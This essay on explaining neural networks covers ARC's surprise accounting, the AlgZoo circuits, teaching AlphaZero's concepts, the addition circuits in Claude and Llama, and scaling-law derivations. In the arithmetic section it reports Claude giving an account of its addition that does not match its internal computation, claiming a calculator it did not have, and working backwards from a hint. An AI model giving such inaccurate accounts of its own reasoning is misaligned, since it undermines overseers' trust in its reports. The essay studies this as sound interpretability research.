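Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible settings of the inputs.

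| What we have noticed | Explanation (bits) | Remaining (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR adds one bit, since it could have been an AND. The NOT gates add another 15 bits, one for each pair of places that could have matched or differed, and the last row adds seven more. The whole pattern shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of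 the other, so one of the two halves is always true and the outputs carry no remaining surprise.

The pattern of NOT gates is real and essential, but on its own it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A partial explanation can therefore look almost worthless on this measure even when it is nearly complete.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing the explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then negating it, so we have no reason to expect an explanation with fewer than 23 bits. By the same test, if a network has memorised unrelated facts and nothing shorter accounts for its answers, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation. The calculation does not depend on whether anyone finds the explanation easy to follow.

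### Finding the second-largest number

ARC published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases for people who hope to understand networks completely. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time, updating their hidden units after each, and then output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has ten weights and two hidden units, and reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC wrote an ideal version by hand. Call the hidden units p and q, both starting at 0. When the network reads a number x, they change as follows:

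new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

The logit for the first position is p − q, and the logit for the second is q − p. If the numbers are 3 and 5, p and q are 3 and 0 after the first number, then 2 and 0 after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is. In general, p − q ends up as the second number minus the first, so this version is always right.

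The trained network's weights are arranged similarly but less tidily. ARC divided the network's possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the difference between the logits is a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four regions, it's enough to check which number has more weight. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. From this small mismatch, ARC calculated that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

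These checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise: 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the rough size of four of them, 4 bits for the simpler regions, and 22 bits for the near-equality in the other regions. ARC thinks this is plausibly as much as training had to get right, and is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every region is already too laborious to count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat several cases together. ARC's estimate of the network's accuracy was about as good as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network, though it is less sure.

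ARC has so far been unable to fully explain the network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden units, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number before the latest (or zero, if they were all negative), and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Others compare the latest number with the largest so far, sometimes leaving out one recent entry. Leaving out an entry can reveal the second largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, the largest number is 7 if the 9 is left out, but it is still 9 if the 3 or the 7 is left out.

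ARC then built a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten entries in turn, and this network was right 99% of the time. But it has 22 hidden units and makes only about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained one, so it is hardly a copy. Most of the 11 units that ARC could not explain are connected to many others. ARC also rounded weights without tracking the errors this caused. As a result, ARC can't derive the 95.3% figure from the weights, and it would consider any method that did so as efficiently as sampling a major breakthrough.

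Two readers of *AlgZoo* have since made some progress. One found a formula for four of the units, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. It explained 99.2% of the variation in their activations, though slightly less in some cases. The other, Martin Keane, found that deleting almost any unit badly hurts the network's accuracy. On Keane's account, the hidden units trace a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle records a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

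In reply, ARC's side asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than just observed. Keane came closer by working out which units are active at each step, since the network's arithmetic is linear once those are known. But Keane wasn't sure this met the request, and the challenge still seems open. Spirals and running maximums are easy to picture, and the readers' descriptions fit the data well, but they don't yet explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90%.

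### How much should an explanation explain?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone will find explanations of this kind for large networks. ARC hopes to build them automatically, with a program that improves the explanation while gradient descent improves the network. Such a program needs a criterion for what to explain. The early language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that come from American politics, and studying its weights won't reveal them. It is sensible to treat this pattern as a fact about the training text and leave it unexplained. But a program that can leave such facts unexplained might do the same with the fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which ARC needs to explain.

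An explanation can also explain too much. Matolcsi imagines a model that encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by the unification standard than one that listed them separately, but a worse account of the model, which doesn't use gravity to connect them. A program that was rewarded for finding such connections might use all its computing time rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

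An ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts. In 2026 ARC made the bolder claim that everything inside a purely computational system has an explanation. Only facts about data from the outside world need to be taken as given, and these should be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough, but "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

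ARC has also stopped trying to decide in advance which behaviours to explain. It now wants one explanation for all the structure that a network has learned, and leaves the unstructured details to the estimating algorithm. It wants to record roughly the facts about the outside world that the model has learned, which should rule out the detour through Newton. ARC accepts that choosing those facts is still a problem.

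This is a reasonable answer to the question of what to explain, but it does little to show that anyone can find the explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The ARC researcher who discussed the word "mechanistic" says that the group doesn't yet have one non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to describe learned structure to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

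### Teaching chess grandmasters

The opposite strategy is to teach people what they don't yet understand. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In a 2025 PNAS study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human experts might lack and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

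The researchers treated a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. In a given position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with a worse one, and looked for a direction that satisfied

v · (activations for the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations for the worse line)

at each step, while keeping as many entries of v as possible at zero. This produces far too many candidates, so they applied two filters. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's own games than from human ones. To check that it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept if the weaker version then did better at choosing the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind.

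The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions without help. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

These results are encouraging but weak. Each stage had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain is about one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the new positions may have been easier for some players. Because AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, the players may also have learned to predict the program's moves without improving their understanding of chess. The grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker network had learned, so their success is little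 evidence about the ideas that the researchers discarded as unteachable.

Even if the gains are real, the players learned from examples, without a theory of why the moves are good. They may have learned to anticipate how a position will develop, which is part of what de Regt means by intelligibility, but they could not have explained how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

### New words for machine concepts

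One obstacle is that the new chess concepts have no names. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will not understand AI systems using existing human vocabulary. Machines' concepts may differ from people's, so a word like "good" can mean one thing to the person who writes a prompt and something else in the model's processing. The three researchers propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn, with each word specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse.

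Researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples show the kind of answer that the word should produce. They made one word that controls the length of answers and another that makes answers more varied. People can use these words in ordinary requests.

But length and variety are human concepts, so these demonstrations mostly show people teaching the model. Learning concepts from the model is harder. In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe their new words in plain language, and tested each description by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some descriptions worked because they contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept but have a similar effect on the model. A person can therefore use a word successfully with a model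 while being wrong about why it works.

### Can people understand everything that matters?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope behind such work the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly the conjecture that people can understand the explanations of the network behaviour that matters. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. If it is, the right response to strange concepts is better teaching and better words. Otherwise, ARC's unreadable explanations may be the only ones available for some behaviours.

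It's hard to say what would refute the claim. Failing to understand the network with 432 weights doesn't refute it, since somebody may succeed later. "Matters" is also so vague that a defender of the claim could exclude awkward cases after the fact. And people can understand something without holding all of it in mind at once, as an engineer can understand a microprocessor without thinking about all its transistors together.

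Surprise accounting allows a fairer test. Suppose a program finds an explanation of some dangerous behaviour, and the explanation's total surprise is a billion bits, about as many as training used to produce the behaviour. We would then have no reason to expect a much shorter explanation. If people also failed to divide this one into parts that they could learn separately, even with new words and long practice, that would be strong evidence against the principle. ARC would have to succeed before anyone could run this test. For now, the evidence for the principle comes from small networks that people have explained and a few chess ideas that researchers chose partly because they were teachable.

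Whether an explanation has to be graspable doesn't depend on whether the principle is true. The account of ARC's circuit is correct because one half negates the other, and it would be correct even if nobody had read it. As Erasmus and colleagues argued, complexity doesn't stop an account from being an explanation, and an algorithm could use one with a billion steps to predict what a network does on inputs nobody had tried. The grandmasters are closer to the reverse case, since they grasped something useful without having an explanation of how AlphaZero works. It therefore makes more sense to treat graspability as a separate demand than as part of what makes something an explanation.

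For some purposes, people still need to be able to grasp the explanation. Someone who receives only ARC's final estimate has to take it largely on trust, even if the reasons are recorded in a file. They can check the estimate against sampling for common events, but not for the very rare ones that ARC cares about most. Before the algorithm can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, somebody also has to specify which outputs count as catastrophic, and that requires people to understand what those outputs would do.

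## How language models add, and how they say they add

Language models can explain their answers when asked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares one of these explanations with the computation behind it. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Most people learned this method at school, but the researchers traced a different one inside the model.

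### Two paths to 95

The model computes the sum along several paths at once. On one path, features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, features respond only to the last digits, and a feature for "6 + 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer.

The "6 + 9" feature is like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, show why the model needs such entries. A feature adds a contribution p from the first number to a contribution q from the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5 and to no other pair. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

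[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations before it can have one for the sum.

A single unit in the model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers found these features by training a second network, in which only a few features are active at a time, to reproduce what the units contribute at each layer. For Claude they used 30 million features, with about 235 active on average for each word or piece of a word. To learn what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and a feature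 for a pair of last digits appears as regularly spaced dots.

Putting the features in place of the units gives a substitute model. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the features miss, and copy the original model's attention, which determines how information moves between words. The direct effect of one feature on another is then easy to calculate:

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

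An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the prompt to the answer. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so they also intervened on Claude itself. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, setting them to the negative of their usual values, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Reversing the features for a last digit of 9 changed it to 91. These answers don't rule out carrying, since a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98. The better evidence against carrying is that the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. In the school method, the tens add up to only 80 until the 1 is carried from the ones column, so disrupting the ones should also have disturbed the size of the total.

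The researchers report that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute without corrections produced the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. A carrying step could exist in the part of Claude that the features miss, though it would have to have little effect on the size path.

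### A familiar account of the wrong computation

Claude's reply meets the familiarity standard very well. It is also correct as arithmetic, and a reader can use it to work out other sums. But it is mostly false as an explanation of why the model wrote 95. The model does look up 6 + 9, so that part is roughly right. However, the reply omits the estimate the researchers found, and it describes carrying a 1, which they did not find.

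Checking the reply against arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish a model's reliability (how well its outputs match the world) from an explanation's faithfulness (how well it matches the model). They warn scientists not to mistake a faithful account of a reliable model for an account of how the world works. A reader of Claude's reply could make the opposite mistake and take a correct account of addition for an account of the model.

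Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. People who write about two-digit sums usually mention carrying, so a model that predicts their words well will mention it too. The training loss compares the model's words with the words in the text, not with the model's activations. Training on sums favours any weights that produce the right digits, whether or not a person would add that way. In experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people became less confident once they had to write out the steps, but Claude produced the steps fluently.

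The model sometimes describes its own reasoning accurately. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched the graph, which showed it working out the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the researchers added a hint about the final answer, the model worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. Changing the hint changed the conclusion of this reasoning, whereas in the square-root problem the model still got the right answer.

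Familiarity with a name can also lead the model to answer a question when it lacks the information. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

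Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap, which Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then used "soft" to rhyme with "out" in a poem. When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think that the model may well understand the scheme, but that the parts of the model that explain the scheme don't sufficiently control the parts that write the poem. Either way, a model's good explanation of a method is weak evidence that the model followed that method.

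These are individual cases, so they don't show how often self-reports are right. Research on models that interpret themselves has grown enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as one of six main approaches to interpretability and devotes a section to validating their self-reports.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open-weight models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. They used short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model affect the answer, they replaced one part's activation with its activation from a different prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

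They then tested the resulting circuit by replacing the activations of everything else with averages. Their score for a model is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, and they define faithfulness as

(score of the circuit − score with everything averaged) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with everything averaged)

The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, where 1 means it did as well as the whole model. Within the circuit's later layers, about 200 units per layer were enough to get the sums right.

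Many of these units follow simple rules. One activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, to an even first number or to a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, many rules each raise the logit of 158 a little, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, a collection of separate rules that together usually give the right answer. They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one rule, counting a match when the problems that most strongly activated the unit overlapped enough with those the rule covers.

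When the researchers switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell less on sums the rule does not cover.

The researchers expected the model to make mistakes on sums covered by too few rules. But when they compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong ones had more relevant units on average. For the wrong answers, the rules had raised the right answer's logit slightly less. They note that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, so the model's own divisions may be different.

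### Adding months in base 10

Language models can also work out which month comes six months after August. Earlier studies had found that they represent the months in a circle, which suggested that they answer by moving round it, much as small networks do clock arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later Meta model. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answers 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

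The researchers looked for a small set of directions in the activations that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month. Copying the right directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. They used only linear maps, because an arbitrarily complicated map could have done the calculation itself. The swap worked more than 95% of the time just before the units of layer 18. Just after them, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the answer itself. The model had evidently begun to combine its inputs in that layer.

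The representation it produces there is an ordinary number. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. When they instead copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to write 14. If it had been moving round a circle of 12 months, 2 and 14 would have been the same point. Across all the month questions, it wrote the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

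The sum itself is spread over several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Most of them can't identify 14 on their own:

| Period | Sums below 50 at the same point as 14 |
|---|---|
| 2 | every even number |
| 5 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34, 39, 44, 49 |
| 10 | 4, 14, 24, 34, 44 |
| 20 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 14 |

The longest periods could in principle be enough on their own, but the shorter ones help separate neighbouring numbers, as the extra frequencies do in the Clock.

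Feucht and colleagues traced most of the layer's contribution to addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of its units. Each belongs to one of the periods. Switching off these 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer cut it only to 86%. Nearly all the units that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

The researchers have not explained how later layers turn 14 into February, and many of the mistakes seem to happen at this step. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the result into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

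### Rules, circles and shared parts

The two accounts largely describe the same kind of unit in different ways. A unit that responds to sums ending in 4 would be a heuristic for Nikankin and colleagues, and part of the circle with period 10 for Feucht and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings in Claude broadly agree with the bag of heuristics and also resemble adding on several circles. But some important features in Claude, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit any simple wave.

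The accounts do differ over organisation. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Feucht and colleagues describe two steps: the model finds the sum, then converts it to a month. The experiment that turned 6 + 8 into February is good evidence that the sum comes first. The periods also look more systematic than the word "bag" suggests, since they all divide 100. But Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, mostly with small numbers, while the bag of heuristics also covers subtraction, multiplication and division. The step from 14 to February could itself be a bag of rules.

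Kitcher would probably welcome one argument that covers months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers:

1. The question asks for the item b places after item a in some sequence.
2. The model converts a to a number and finds a + b on circles whose periods divide 100.
3. Later layers convert a + b to an item in that sequence, which becomes the answer.

This is unification in Kitcher's sense because we can derive many answers by filling in the blanks in one pattern of argument. The reuse of the 28 units is a separate fact, because small networks that add on a clock can all fit one pattern without sharing any parts. The three games on the old microprocessor needed many of the same transistors, but that did not give anyone a common explanation of the games.

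When a model does reuse parts, we can test the predictions of the shared explanation. Claude's "6 + 9" feature, for example, is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model wrote 1998.

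Judging explanations by unification would not have given researchers a reason to doubt their first guess about months. If Llama had used circles with 12, 7 and 24 positions, the same pattern would have explained both Llama and the small networks, with only the modulus left to fill in. Kitcher could fairly reply that this pattern fails once the experimental results are among the facts to derive, but researchers needed interventions to get those results.

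It is also unclear how far the base-10 explanation extends to other models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (*Beyond the Readout*, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B, a Google model that can read sums from text or images. They looked for the directions in its activations that control the answer. Those most closely aligned with circles accounted for only 23% of the combined effect of all these directions, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be partly because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama can write 14 as a single unit of text.

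Gemma represents the relations between numbers in much the same way for text and images, but along different directions. When Juan and colleagues took the directions that control answers in text and used them on images, or the reverse, they recovered 53% of the effect for the same operation. After applying one rotation and a change of scale, they recovered 91%.

### Whether there is such a thing as "the" addition circuit

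Queloz and Beckmann argue that phrases such as "the addition circuit" hide how many parts are involved. They distinguish cases where several parts have to work together because none is enough alone, as with Claude's estimate and last digit, from cases where a model has several circuits that could each do the whole task.

Queloz and Beckmann rely mainly on *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 study of GPT-2 by Chen and colleagues, for the second possibility. The study searched for a small set of connections that could perform a task with the rest of the network masked, then searched again while penalising connections it had already used. Across twenty searches, it found several circuits with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann also cite experiments in which researchers suppressed a part of GPT-2 that copies names, and backup parts in later layers compensated.

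A model that leaves a well-understood circuit idle may be using another good circuit rather than guessing. A method can also be accurate as a whole even if one part of it is a crude rule. For 36 + 59, "somewhere near 92" is a poor answer by itself, but combined with the last digit, 5, it gives the correct sum of 95.

For arithmetic, the evidence that circuits work together is much stronger than the evidence that some are spare. Llama's accuracy fell to 24% without the 28 units, so the rest of the model could not make up for most of the loss. The searches in GPT-2 have the same weakness as the tests on XOR networks, because both test each circuit with the rest of the network masked. Queloz and Beckmann call Llama's mechanism "truly general and reliable", which is too generous for a model that gets 18% of the questions about months wrong.

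Their argument therefore counts against demanding a single sequence of steps that a model always follows, but not against looking for mechanisms. Physiologists can safely speak of "the sodium current", although it passes through many channels, because they know how the channels' contributions add up. We can likewise refer to one circuit when explaining Llama's addition if we describe how its parts combine and what happens when some are missing. Feucht and colleagues did this for two units that distinguish odd sums from even ones. When they switched off both, probability moved from the right month to the neighbouring months, as we would expect if the other circles still placed the sum in roughly the right area.

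## Scaling laws: explaining networks by general regularities

Each explanation of how language models do addition covers one skill in a few models. A scaling law covers nearly everything a language model predicts and holds for whole families of models, but it doesn't describe what happens inside them.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of p, its loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. As models get bigger and see more text, the average falls roughly as

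loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (weights and biases) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The rest are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "For lunch we had".

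In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the parameters divides the second term by 2^0.34, or 1.27, a cut of about 21%. Halving the term takes nearly eight times as many parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Doubling that model's parameters would lower its total loss by less than 1%.

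An earlier fit, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, led to different advice. It used power laws with no irreducible term, and its exponent for parameters was only 0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the whole loss by 5%. For ten times as much computing power, Kaplan's team recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example, which beat a DeepMind model four times its size trained on about a fifth as much text. Later studies traced much of the disagreement to how the 2020 team counted parameters and computation, and to the training settings for its smaller models.

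The 2022 estimates are also uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered data from the published graphs and refitted them, which gave a = 0.35, b = 0.37 and an irreducible loss of 1.82. Developers also often ignore the advice to grow size and data equally, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla used. The general form of the law still holds within a family of similar networks, but the constants vary with the training text and method. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

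### Kepler before and after Newton

On the deductive-nomological model, the formula seems to explain Chinchilla's loss. The model's size and data are the particular conditions, the scaling law is the general law, and the loss follows. But we can also rearrange the formula:

N = [A / (loss − E − B/D^b)]^(1/a)

If a company published a model's loss and the amount of training data but kept its size secret, we could use a scaling law to estimate the size. But the loss would not explain the size, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height. In both cases, we can tell which explains which by changing one and seeing whether the other changes. Training a larger model lowers the loss, but scrambling a model's weights raises its loss without changing the number of weights.

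The law does explain something, because we can use it to estimate roughly what Chinchilla's loss would have been with half the parameters, which nobody could work out from a list of its weights. But it doesn't show why the loss falls as a power of size, why the exponent is about a third, or where the law stops applying. It must fail for small enough models, since the formula gives a loss of over 400 for a model with one parameter, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8.

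Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, which people observed as regularities long before they could explain them. Kepler's third law, from 1619, is that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the law correctly predicts that its year lasts √(5.2³), or 11.9, Earth years. But Kepler had no good explanation for why the relation involved a square and a cube.

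Newton did. A planet moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². If gravity supplies this acceleration, and equals GM/r² for a Sun of mass M, then

T² = (4π²/GM) × r³

The cube in Kepler's law comes from the square in the law of gravity. If gravity weakened as 1/r³ instead, T² would be proportional to r⁴. The same derivation works for Jupiter's moons, with Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's. The law of gravity also explains why planets depart slightly from Kepler's law, since they attract each other as well.

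Newton gave no mechanism for gravity, and contemporaries such as Huygens and Leibniz objected to a force that acts across empty space. His derivation was a great success by the standard of unification but did badly by those of mechanism and familiarity. A derivation of the scaling laws could therefore be a great advance without describing any part of a network, but it should give the exponents and show where the laws fail.

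### Three derivations

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the k-th most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network with room for n skills still fails wherever it needs one of the others, and adding up those failures gives approximately

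remaining error ∝ 1/n^a

If the number of skills is proportional to the number of parameters, this is the size term in the scaling law. The same assumptions give an exponent for data. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, the rarest skill a network can learn has a frequency of about 1/D, and the error falls as 1/D^(a/(1+a)). With a = 0.34, that exponent is 0.25, which is fairly close to Hoffmann's 0.28 but well below the 0.37 in the later fit. Whether the theory agrees with the measured exponent therefore depends on which fit we use.

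Michaud's team tested the idea on networks that had to learn many small puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks solved each puzzle quite suddenly, but their average performance across all the puzzles improved smoothly. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary on the paper by Simon and colleagues, suggests that a successful calculation of the exponents would help test whether a language model's smooth loss also hides many small jumps. But nobody has an independent list of a language model's skills. The exponent a comes from an assumption about how often the skills are useful, so the theory gives 0.34 only if the assumption is chosen to produce that value.

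A second derivation, by Yizhou Liu and colleagues in 2025, starts from the fact that a model has many more features than dimensions to store them in, so features must share dimensions and interfere with one another. For two random directions in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. If this interference causes most of the reducible loss, doubling a network's width should halve that loss. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as depth × width², and designers tend to make wider models deeper too. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as width³, so the loss should fall as 1/N^(1/3). The predicted exponent of 1/3 is very close to 0.34.

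Liu and colleagues checked this in small artificial networks where they could control the amount of sharing. With a lot of sharing, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m regardless of how common the features were. With little sharing, it depended on how common they were, much as in Michaud's theory. In several families of open language models, the overlaps also shrank roughly as 1/m. This is good evidence that the models share dimensions as the theory requires, but weaker evidence that sharing causes their loss. Researchers could also test the theory on a family of models that grew only in width, which should have a different exponent for parameters, nearer to a half.

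Both theories are mainly about size. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements to explain the data term by how far back in a text a model can usefully look.

The first is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, the strongest correlation falls as 1/n^β. A model has to detect this correlation in a limited amount of text, where random noise is about 1/√D. It can therefore use context only up to the distance at which the two are equal, which is

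n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how much additional context helps. When the previous n tokens are known, the uncertainty about the next one exceeds its minimum by an amount that falls as 1/n^γ. Putting n* in place of n gives

loss − irreducible loss ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β))

| | TinyStories (children's stories written by AI) | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
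| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Increase in usable context when the data doubles | 48% | 45% |
| Fall in reducible loss when the data doubles | 12% | 9% |

The team trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents matched the predictions, within the margin of error, at all eight points tested on the WikiText curve and at up to ten of the first twelve on the TinyStories curve. In a second, more demanding test, they plotted a separate learning curve for each context length. These curves looked quite different, but when the team rescaled the data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^γ, they fell almost on top of one another, as the theory requires.

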